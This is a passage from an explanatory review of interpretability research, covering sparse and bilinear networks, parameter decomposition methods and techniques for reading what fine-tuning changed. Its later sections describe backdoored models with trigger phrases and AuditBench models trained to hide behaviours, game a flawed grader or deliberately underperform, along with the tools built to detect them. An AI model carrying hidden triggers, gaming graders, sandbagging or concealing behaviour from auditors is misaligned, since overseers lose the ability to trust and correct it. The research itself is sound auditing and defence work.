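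A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), uses two complementary checks to define when a single weight counts as interpretable. It applies them to a sparse model of code, a sparse and a dense model of short stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, a far larger share than in the dense ones. The study also reports that a large fraction of all the parameters in sparse models can be explained individually, but that fraction includes the zeros, which are trivial to explain and make up nearly all the weights of the sparsest models. The share of nonzero weights that passed is therefore more informative.

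### Readable networks and the networks people use

The two designs need very different amounts of computation. In the language models of Pearce and colleagues, bilinear layers performed as well as a standard alternative for the same training time, and slightly worse for the same amount of data. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to compete with the most capable ones. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its ability and its readability, but most of the extra computation goes to weights that are zero.

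For a small classifier in a sensitive application, a bilinear layer seems a good choice, since it has little downside and its eigenvectors can reveal problems such as reliance on edge pixels. It helps much less in deep networks, where researchers first need features from another method. Even in a shallow network, an eigenvector may not have a single meaning, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular even when the patterns that matter for a class are not.

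Neither design helps directly with a classifier that already exists. One could train a readable network on the same data and study that instead, but the new network might solve the task differently. Zhong and colleagues got a different algorithm for addition just by making attention constant. Switching to bilinear layers or removing 99.9% of the weights is a much larger change.

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by training a sparse model with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at each layer. Training rewards accurate predictions when part of the computation runs in one model and the rest in the other. The researchers then changed the single channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string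 with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These results suggest that the two models represent quotation marks in corresponding ways. They are weaker evidence about the steps in between, because two models can share a representation and use it differently, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms do with their circles. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They propose using bridges to study narrow but important behaviour in large models, such as deception or refusals, instead of trying to explain everything.

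The other option is to look for better units in the dense network itself, which is the aim of parameter decomposition. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* treats sparse models as a place to develop methods for explaining weights until researchers find a more readable way to divide up dense ones.

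## Splitting weight matrices into separate mechanisms

Reading the weights of an ordinary dense network requires deciding which parts to read. The network's computations needn't follow the divisions its architecture defines, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. One neuron can take part in unrelated computations, as InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron does. A single computation can also involve many parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that several attention heads in one layer of a four-layer language model jointly produce the model's attention to recent tokens.

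### Grouping neurons by their connections

One option is to keep neurons whole and sort them into larger groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats each network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose connection strengths are the absolute values of the weights. The spectral clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into 12 groups, with strong connections inside groups and weak ones between them.

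A grouping's score, called the n-cut, is the sum of 12 ratios, one for each group. Each ratio is the total strength of the connections leaving the group divided by the sum of its neurons' connection strengths. The n-cut is at most 12, and a lower value means cleaner groups. Fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training and usually lower afterwards.

A few large weights can lower the n-cut by chance, so Filan and colleagues shuffled each layer's weights and compared the n-cut with that of the original network. Published ImageNet classifiers had cleaner groups than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Smaller convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 mostly did no better than their shuffled versions, except when training combined dropout (randomly switching neurons off) with pruning (removing small weights).

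Some evidence suggests that the groups relate to function. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side. Compared with those in shuffled networks, the groups were more cleanly separated when the task was to add the digits, which encourages separate processing of each half, than when both halves showed the same digit. But the graph doesn't show what any group computes, and rescaling a ReLU neuron can change the groups without changing the network's output. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also grouped neurons by the correlations between their activations, which requires data. Both methods put each neuron in a single group, even if it has several meanings.

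### Singular value decomposition

SVD can divide a neuron's weights among several pieces, since each piece is a direction that may involve many neurons. In a 2022 post, Beren Millidge and Sid Black called the pieces of transformer weight matrices "highly interpretable". But Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe the interpretability of such methods as limited.

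The earlier example of superposition shows one reason. Three features share two neurons, using directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ that are 120 degrees apart. These directions are the columns of the matrix W that writes the features into the neurons. Because W is a 2 × 3 matrix, SVD gives at most two pieces for three features. The pieces have perpendicular output directions, so at least two of the features need both pieces. The two pieces also have the same strength, about 1.22, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane give an equally valid SVD.

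SVD also decomposes one matrix at a time and ignores what later layers do with that matrix's output. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, add that each SVD piece usually connects to almost every input and output of its matrix, so even a circuit with few pieces has many connections. They instead approximate the matrix with pieces that each have few connections. On GPT-2 Small, these pieces reproduced the same behaviour with fewer connections than SVD pieces or randomly chosen directions.

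### Pieces that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition also divides a matrix into rank-one pieces:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each piece has an input direction V and an output direction U. If the layer's input is a, the piece computes the number V·a and adds that multiple of U to the output. Unlike in SVD, the directions needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the rank of the matrix. In the example with three features, W can therefore have one piece per feature:

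W = u₁(1, 0, 0) + u₂(0, 1, 0) + u₃(0, 0, 1)

There are infinitely many ways to write W as such a sum, so the method imposes further conditions. As few pieces as possible should matter on any one input, and removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the network's output. If only the first feature is present, the second and third pieces output zero, so removing all or part of either or both has no effect.

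This has to work for every combination of removed pieces. Suppose the two neurons feed into the identity matrix, I, which copies its input unchanged. Someone could invent three pieces, u₁u₁ᵀ, u₂u₂ᵀ and u₃u₃ᵀ, to copy one feature each. These add up to 1.5·I, so a leftover piece of −0.5·I is needed to bring the total to I. When only the first feature is present, its own piece gives the right output, and everything else can be removed at once. But removing only the leftover makes the output 1.5 times its correct size. The invented pieces therefore fail the test, which is the right result because the matrix doesn't treat the three features separately.

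Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which, without this condition, one could invent a component for every training example that reproduces the network's answer to that example. The result would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works.

### From gradient estimates to random masks

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Its parameter components are full-sized: each one contains a value for every weight in the network. Training adjusts them to reduce three losses:

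- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
- The minimality loss compares the original output with the output of a network built from only the k components that seem most important for the input. APD estimates importance from gradients.
- The simplicity loss penalises the singular values of each active component's matrices, so that components span few directions and layers.

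APD recovered the expected mechanisms in three toy networks, with small errors. But 100 components take up 100 times as much memory as the network, and the user has to guess k. Gradients can also be misleading, since they measure only the effect of a tiny change. If a component keeps a ReLU neuron switched off, the gradient through that neuron is zero, even though removing the whole component might switch the neuron on.

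Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method called SPD. SPD uses rank-one pieces of single matrices, which need much less memory, and tests a piece's importance by actually removing it. Each piece has a causal importance g for each input, from 0 (the piece can be removed completely) to 1 (all of it has to stay). Small neural networks, trained together with the pieces, predict these values.

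During training, SPD multiplies each piece by a random number called a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.2, it is at least 0.2. A reconstruction loss penalises any difference between the outputs of the masked network and the original. A second version of this loss masks one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy. SPD keeps APD's faithfulness loss and adds an importance loss, the sum of gᵖ over all pieces for some positive power p.

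The importance loss pushes every g towards 0, while the reconstruction loss pushes g up wherever removing a piece hurts reconstruction. Without the importance loss, training could set every g to 1 and remove nothing.

On a toy network that stores five features in two neurons, SPD found five components with the correct directions and about 99% of the correct length, compared with about 90% for APD's components. In a version with an identity matrix inserted between the layers, SPD split that matrix into two components, the smallest number of rank-one components that can add up to a rank-two matrix. APD failed on this version.

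APD and SPD gave different results on another toy network, which uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. Both methods divided the incoming weights into 100 pieces, one per function. APD also split the outgoing weights into about 100 components, but SPD split them into 50 pieces that were nearly always needed together, effectively forming one large component. The researchers hadn't known in advance which result was right, but they now think APD's was wrong because k was poorly chosen. SPD's result also depends on its settings. When the importance loss was too strong, SPD also split the outgoing weights into roughly one piece per function, but its reconstructions got worse.

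Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. Of the 96 active pieces, one was active only on "Woods", and suppressing its direction in the original model made "golf" much less likely with little effect on the basketball sentence. They also noticed that when a decomposition has to account for only a few examples, the spare pieces can be trained into a circuit that the original network doesn't contain. They tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

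### Searching for the most damaging masks

With thousands of pieces, random masks are unlikely to hit the combination that does the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues' latest method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for bad combinations. It adjusts the masks step by step to make the output error as large as possible, without going below any piece's causal importance, and then trains the pieces to withstand those masks. It has five loss terms:

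| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Output errors under the worst masks the search finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Output errors under random masks |
| Importance minimality | The total causal importance on each input |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that matter on many inputs |
| Leftover size | The difference between W and the sum of the pieces |

VPD treats the leftover as an extra component with a causal importance of 0. The components then always sum to exactly W, but training has to make the network work without the leftover.

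The frequency term is there because a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs, for example if both write to the same output direction. Suppose such a piece has an importance of 1 on eight tokens in a batch, four for each job. The importance loss is 8 whether the piece stays whole or is split in two (4 + 4). The frequency term multiplies each importance by log₂(1 + the piece's total importance in the batch). This gives 8·log₂9, or about 25, for the combined piece and 2·4·log₂5, or about 19, for the two separate ones, so training favours the split.

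### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. They split its 24 weight matrices (not counting those that convert to and from tokens) into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were still in use after training, and on average 205 of those had a causal importance above zero at any one position.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss as the pieces.

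| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Late in training, even small improvements in loss take a lot of computation. A model reduced to the pieces judged important has a loss close to the original's, but it is only as good as the original was after 12% of its training. Those pieces leave out most of what the model learned after that point.

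Many pieces are easy to interpret. One matters on coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on words about position in time. In the second layer, a query piece and a key piece matter on nearly every token, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. They have substantial weights in several heads, and removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention.

The usual alternative to VPD is a transcoder, a wide network trained to reproduce a layer's output while using few of its own units at a time. Given more units, a transcoder tends to split broad features into narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, while the number of units the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to their size.

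VPD also lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active units. But it was trained on the whole model's output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce individual layers. When both had the same training objective, VPD's advantage disappeared, although VPD did better than the transcoders when tested on a different objective from the one used in training.

The researchers also edited the model by hand to make it complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They wanted it to predict "o" after characters such as a colon, without changing what it does with colons elsewhere. They found a piece that matters mostly at the start of emoticons and replaced its output direction with one that makes "o" more likely. The edit worked, with some side effects.

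For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to the original weights. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit at the same success rate. One trained on ten examples did better than the hand edit on text near emoticons but worse on text in general. They chose the task because the model had pieces devoted to emoticons, so this was a favourable case for their method.

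The decomposition's most serious weakness appears when the search for damaging masks runs longer. With 20 steps, the divergence between the masked and original models' predictions is 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. It rises to 3.8 with 80 steps, 25 with 160 and 40 with 320. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore have a very large effect on the model's predictions.

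Bushnaq and colleagues argue against demanding complete robustness, because many tiny effects from nearly unused parts can add up under a thorough enough search. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, but they expect that much more is achievable.

One of their examples shows why the question matters in practice. They found a circuit of pieces that predicts the closing angle bracket in mathematical notation, then removed the pieces that carry the output of one attention layer. With all the unimportant pieces switched off, the circuit still predicted the bracket with near certainty. But removing the same pieces from the original model lowered the bracket's probability from 55% to 1.5%. The usual test, switching off everything outside the circuit, would have suggested that the model doesn't need them.

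### Smaller targets and larger models

In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called VPD "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later work has mostly found ways to avoid the difficulty and heavy computation of applying it to a whole large model.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed decomposing only the part of a model that handles chosen inputs. The rest of each matrix goes into a single catch-all component. During training, the model must handle the chosen inputs without the catch-alls. It also trains on ordinary text, with the catch-alls always on. This is necessary because the chosen inputs alone don't determine how the separated components affect the model on other inputs.

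On the same 67-million-parameter model, this method extracted 1,638 pieces for CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. It used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but did much worse on every other language tested (a divergence of 2 or more).

Vigouroux and Sharkey then decomposed a larger, 12-layer model to find how it completes two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They swapped the output directions between matching pieces in two places, and the model then predicted "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas. Its predictions on other text barely changed, even where "np" or "pd" appeared in unrelated contexts.

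The training did not reward pieces for working after such a swap, so this is better evidence than good reconstruction. The task was easy, though, because it involved two short memorised sequences. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that if a network has several redundant mechanisms for a task, the decomposition may keep one and leave the others in the catch-all.

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues scaled parameter decomposition to models with billions of parameters by decomposing one matrix at a time. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns features of the activations together with pieces of the weights, and uses each feature to switch one piece on or off. Training compares the pieces' combined output with the original matrix's output, so it doesn't depend on a signal from the model's final output.

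Interpretability was measured by giving a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which another piece was active, and asking it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Model | VPD | Transcoder version | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no easier to interpret than chance. ASPD also did better at editing. When Cao and colleagues removed ASPD's pieces from Qwen-3-8B to change one chosen feature, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD's pieces. These tests used VPD on single matrices of deep models, for which its developers hadn't tuned it. But Yan and colleagues also found that VPD's error on one matrix of GPT-2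 Small stayed too high for a fair comparison of circuits.

ASPD achieves this by dropping some of the original requirements. Its pieces don't have to add up to W, and its training doesn't test whether inactive pieces can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements and found mixed or negative effects. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, and on Qwen-3-8B the transcoder version was about as interpretable as ASPD. ASPD, the method that works on the largest model, is therefore closer to explaining what a matrix does on typical data than to dividing up its weights.

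### Why the weights are not enough

APD, SPD, VPD and both later methods all need data as well as weights, because whether a piece matters depends on the input. Different data can change which decomposition of the three-feature matrix is better, even though its weights stay the same. If the first two features always occur together at equal strength, a better decomposition has one piece that reads their sum and another that reads their difference. The difference is always zero, so the second piece never matters and the first handles both features.

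Yan and colleagues' sparse method can use the weights alone or the weights and data together. When they limited each version to a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the version without data approximated the weights more closely, with a relative error of 0.37 against 0.42. But the version with data reproduced the model's behaviour better, because it placed its nonzero entries where they mattered for typical activations. The version without data still produced useful pieces for building circuits, though choosing which pieces belong to a circuit again required examples of the task.

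### Are the pieces real mechanisms?

Braun and colleagues think components could justifiably be called a network's mechanisms if they add up to its weights, only a few are needed on any input, and each is as simple as possible. On toy networks with known mechanisms, the methods come close to finding such components. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues more cautiously call the components "candidates" and note that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist.

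If the network determines the pieces, decomposing it a second time should produce the same ones. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when they ran full VPD twice from different random starts, the best-matching directions had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for outputs and 0.51 for inputs. Random directions in so many dimensions would usually match much less well, so the runs found some common structure, but the individual pieces were often quite different. Their targeted decompositions agreed more closely, especially in the input directions. Two runs can differ without either being wrong, because pieces that always act together can divide the same space in many ways, as with the 50 pieces of outgoing weights in the toy network.

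The definition of "simple" is also partly a choice. VPD favours rank-one pieces that matter rarely, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think this is the best measure of how simple a computation is. Some of their pieces still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the piece's input direction or against it. Even a perfect set of pieces wouldn't show how they combine inside the nonlinear neurons. The researchers can trace how strongly one piece influences another, but they haven't worked out this part of the mechanism.

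*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition, because mechanisms in biology often contain smaller mechanisms and the right level of description depends on the question being asked. It suggests judging decompositions by how well they support prediction and intervention. By that standard, the numpy and pandas swap is the best evidence so far that some pieces correspond to something the network uses, because the researchers predicted the result before they changed the weights.

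## Reading what fine-tuning changed in a language model

Most of the mechanisms in a language model come from its original training on huge amounts of text. People who download a model often have a narrower question. Someone has fine-tuned a public model, meaning trained it further on a smaller dataset, and they want to know what changed. If they have the weights of both versions, they can subtract one from the other:

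ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

Given the same input a, a layer's outputs before and after fine-tuning differ by ΔW·a, where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights. ΔW therefore contains everything that fine-tuning did to that layer. Subtracting the original weights removes what the model could already do, and differences in neuron order are rarely a problem because the fine-tuned model started from the original.

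Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used SVD to find directions that reveal backdoors in fine-tuned models. Their main method decomposes the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

Even the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's, called the update, contains a lot that isn't specific to one fine-tune. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) took two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each update acts on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Finding what is special about an update therefore requires comparing it with other updates as well as with the base model.

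### LoRA adapters and their ambiguity

Training every weight of a large model is expensive, so people often train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. The adapter's update to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

When the rank is 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. Suppose B = (3, 4)ᵀ and A = (4, −3). The rows of ΔW = BA are then (12, −9) and (16, −12). For an input a, the adapter computes the number A·a and adds B times that number to the layer's output. For the input (1, 0), the number is 4, so the output changes by (12, 16). For (3, 4), the number is 0, so the output doesn't change.

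Doubling B and halving A gives (6, 8)ᵀ and (2, −1.5), whose product is the same ΔW. In general, (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible r × r matrix G, where r is the rank. Here G is the number 2. At higher ranks G can also mix the columns of B, which allows many more versions than reordering and rescaling ReLU neurons does. Two adapter files can therefore contain completely different numbers and have exactly the same effect.

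Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity before passing the weights to a metanetwork. They start with QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as perpendicular vectors of length 1 multiplied by a small matrix. At rank 1, this only separates length from direction. B becomes 5 times (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ and A becomes 5 times (0.8, −0.6), and the lengths multiply to 25. The doubled and halved versions have the same directions, and their lengths, 10 and 2.5, also multiply to 25.

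At higher ranks, multiplying the two small matrices gives an r × r core. The SVD of this core, combined with the directions from the QR step, gives the SVD of ΔW without building the full matrix. The result is the same for any B and A with the same product, except that the signs need a fixed rule and directions with equal strengths remain arbitrary.

Han and colleagues then trained a transformer on these directions and strengths. It predicted the accuracy of a small Llama model's adapters on school science questions with a correlation of 0.99. For adapters of an image generator, each trained on celebrity photographs with certain facial attributes, it identified the attributes with an AUC of 0.90. The AUC was lower for bird traits (0.74) and for language model adapters trained on texts expressing particular emotions (0.61).

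The ambiguity did more harm when predicting facial attributes than when predicting accuracy. Among methods that used B and A as they were, the best AUC for facial attributes was 0.61, while the best correlation for accuracy was 0.92. GLNet, an earlier metanetwork with the symmetry built into its layers, also reached an AUC of 0.90 for facial attributes. As with model zoos, high scores on adapters from the collections used for training may not carry over to other collections.

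Results for adapters may not apply to fine-tuning in general either. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices whose SVDs have very different structures.

### Labelling the strongest directions

Unlike W2T, which can only predict labels chosen in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan's WeightWatch can find things that nobody thought to look for. In each layer, it takes the 20 strongest output directions of the update to the attention block and the 20 strongest of the update to the block of neurons that follows. It then tracks how closely the model's activations align with each direction during ordinary use, and flags any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far. On nine kinds of backdoored model, it flagged 93 to 100% of the outputs produced with a trigger and fewer than 1% of harmless inputs.

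The researchers also applied WeightWatch to popular chat models and identified what several directions stood for, including mathematical problem solving, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For one model, OLMo, they could check their findings against the published fine-tuning data. SVD finds the directions, but researchers have to label them by looking at which texts activate them, so a behaviour that doesn't occur in the texts they examine gets no label. They also can't look only at the strongest direction, because it isn't always the informative one. In one backdoored model, the direction that separated prompts with and without the trigger was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

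A rank-one adapter is easier to label because it reduces each input to one number, A·a. Hand-picked examples in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) include a component that is active on the word "Wait" and another that is active on single-letter variables in mathematics. The post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reduces a whole update to its strongest direction, in an attempt to keep a hidden behaviour while removing the training that conceals it. It acknowledges that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to store separate behaviours in separate directions.

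Khilar's method needs no texts to label its results, because it compares the update with the vocabulary directly. For each token, it measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token, then calculates how unusual this is compared with a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model. In one model, the backdoor was triggered by prompts beginning with "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

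However, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar reset all the weights the method reads to their base values, so those weights are not what makes the backdoor work. The method finds a trace of the trigger in them but doesn't explain how the model responds to it.

### Training a model to describe its own update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, get descriptions in plain language by using the fine-tuned model itself. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT):

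1. They choose a topic, such as Harry Potter, and have a language model generate conversations that fit it.
2. They fine-tune the base model on those conversations, and repeat this for thousands of topics.
3. They train one extra LoRA adapter so that any of the fine-tuned models, with this adapter added, answers the question "What topic have you been trained on?" correctly. The fine-tuned weights stay fixed.
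4. They add the same adapter to a fine-tuned model that wasn't part of its training, and ask the question again.

In the main test, each model referred to its topic only if the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With the DIT adapter, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76. Without it, their answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses of the topic based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although it had never been trained on such triggers.

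In another test, each model had learned to write news stories about one invented event, and the task was to produce a headline for that event. A DIT adapter trained for this task scored 4.22. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, barely better than using no adapter.

DIT also failed to recover the secret codes. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the code instead of the topic, but the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five base models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behaviour, much as it is hard to find a password from a program that only checks it. Khilar's results show that some triggers can be read from weights, but Khilar's method had to name only one token of a phrase, while DIT had to produce all three digits of a code.

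DIT's adapter works inside the running model, so it may be reading only the activations that the weights produce. Goel and colleagues say it is an open question whether the adapter mainly interprets these activations or the weights themselves.

The failure to transfer between tasks seems partly due to scale. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model, using several quite different categories of behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

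The adapter was better at getting models to report separate behaviours than what connects them. One test model had learned 52 habits that all served to get high scores from a flawed grading system. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them but never stated the goal behind them. False reports were also common. For two models that deliberately underperform, 33% of answers mentioned this behaviour, but so did 16% of answers from models without it.

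In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that these adapters tend to memorise the models they train on. To counter this, they average the weights of two fine-tuned models and train the adapter to describe both behaviours, which creates new examples without more fine-tuning. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

### Answering questions from the weights

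LoRAcles are language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them, without running the fine-tuned model. One *LoRAcle* is built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. SVD first reduces the adapter to its 16 strongest directions for each of seven kinds of weight matrix in each of 48 layers, or 5,376 directions in all. The base model then processes a prompt with 5,376 placeholders, and each direction is added to the activations at one of them. A separate adapter is trained so that the base model can use these directions in its answers. In one example from the training data for *LoRAcles*, the question is what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer describes practical advice on managing asthma.

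De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report in *LoRAcles* that performance improves steadily with more training data, up to 100,000 adapters. They also report the best results so far on AuditBench and the first non-trivial success at describing triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. However, they say that LoRAcles often make things up and mention only the most prominent changes, which limits their usefulness for fine-tunes that changed many things.

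### Reading the weights or running the adapter

These methods used different tasks and adapters, so their scores don't show whether it is better to read an adapter or to run it. *From LoRA to Language* (Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. It used "skills", which are documents that tell a language model how to do a task, such as reviewing code. An existing program had converted each document into a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B, and the goal was to reconstruct the document from the adapter.

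The writers read the weights in different ways. The keyword writer gets a list of words that the update's output directions make more likely. The instruction writer also gets the 30 most relevant lines from a large collection of other skill documents, chosen by a model that reads the weights. The soft-prompt writer gets both, plus a learned encoding of the complete adapter. By contrast, the Executing Writer, like DIT, is a small adapter trained to make the adapted model itself write the document.

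A judge model compared each result with a fixed list of the original's key instructions. The table gives the percentage recovered for 37 test skills.

| Method | Runs the adapter | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar training document | No | 26.9 | – |
| Keyword writer | No | 16.1 | 3.3 |
| Instruction writer | No | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Soft-prompt writer | No | 22.7 | 22.5 |
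| Executing Writer, adapter only | Yes | 38.7 | 1.5 |
| Executing Writer, with retrieved text | Yes | 43.7 | 1.3 |

The last column is a control in which the method receives the adapter of a different skill. A score that hardly falls didn't depend on the adapter. The soft-prompt writer's encoding of the adapter contributed almost nothing to its score, but without this control it would look like the best of the three writers that only read weights. Its score probably came from the retrieved lines, since the instruction writer, which has the same text and no encoding, did about as well.

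Copying the most similar training document beat those three writers, mainly because some test skills had near-copies in the training data. On the 30 skills without near-copies, copying recovered 15.3%, while the Executing Writers still recovered 37 to 40%. A second judge scored every method higher and also put the Executing Writers well ahead.

Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues also measured how much better each method predicts the original text with the right adapter than with a wrong one. For a 1,000-token document, the advantage was about one bit (the information in a yes-or-no answer) for the soft prompt, about 180 bits for keywords and retrieved lines together, and more than 5,000 bits for the Executing Writers. Part of that last figure arises because a wrong adapter makes the Executing Writers' predictions worse than having no adapter. The right adapter's advantage over no adapter was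 about 2,000 bits.

The one-bit result applies to this encoder, not to weights in general. On 181 unfamiliar fine-tunes, the LoRAcle's average loss was 1.80 with the right directions, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with those of another fine-tune. Its advantage over random directions is about one bit per answer token, compared with one bit for a whole document with this encoder. The tasks differ, since the LoRAcle summarises a fine-tune rather than reproducing a text, but its weights-only input clearly affects what it writes.

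### Adapters that learned only the behaviour

The Executing Writer recovered 90 to 93% of the instructions from adapters trained to recite their document word for word, at the highest rank tested. Its results depend on training that stored the document, but in practice adapters usually learn from examples of good answers.

To imitate this, the researchers had a model answer about 240 requests for each of 41 skills with the document in its prompt, then trained an adapter to give the same answers without the document. These adapters provided 47 to 58% of the improvement that the original documents give on test tasks, so they had clearly learned something. Yet the Executing Writers recovered only 1 to 2% of the instructions from the adapters, and the documents they wrote did not help on the tasks. In a smaller experiment, a writer trained on such adapters recovered about 7%.

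An AI agent did better by running the base and adapted models on the same tasks, comparing their actions and writing instructions based on the differences. In a text game about household chores, the base model won 25% of games and the adapted model won 81%. With the agent's instructions in its prompt, the base model won 58%.

In the wrong-adapter control, the agent studied an adapter for an unrelated task, and its instructions still raised the base model to 52%. A capable agent can work out most of what helps in the game on its own, so useful and even correct instructions don't show that it learned them from the adapter.

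The adapter made a clear difference when nobody could have guessed the behaviour. The researchers trained two adapters to play the same game, each with a different pointless extra step, such as typing "inventory" just before the winning move. The agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 attempts and never stated the other adapter's rule. For an adapter that converts commands into configuration files using arbitrary conventions, the agent's instructions produced exactly correct files 21% of the time, while instructions based on a wrong adapter never did.

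### Identifying an update and stating its content

A small model that reads only an adapter's weights picked the correct document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. The best weights-only writer recovered 22% of the instructions, but writing a document takes far more information than choosing one from a list. Picking one of 237 takes about 8 bits, while a 1,000-token document takes about 2,500 bits beyond what the base model can already predict. The 180 bits from keywords and retrieved lines are therefore more than enough to identify the skill, but less than a tenth of what writing the document requires.

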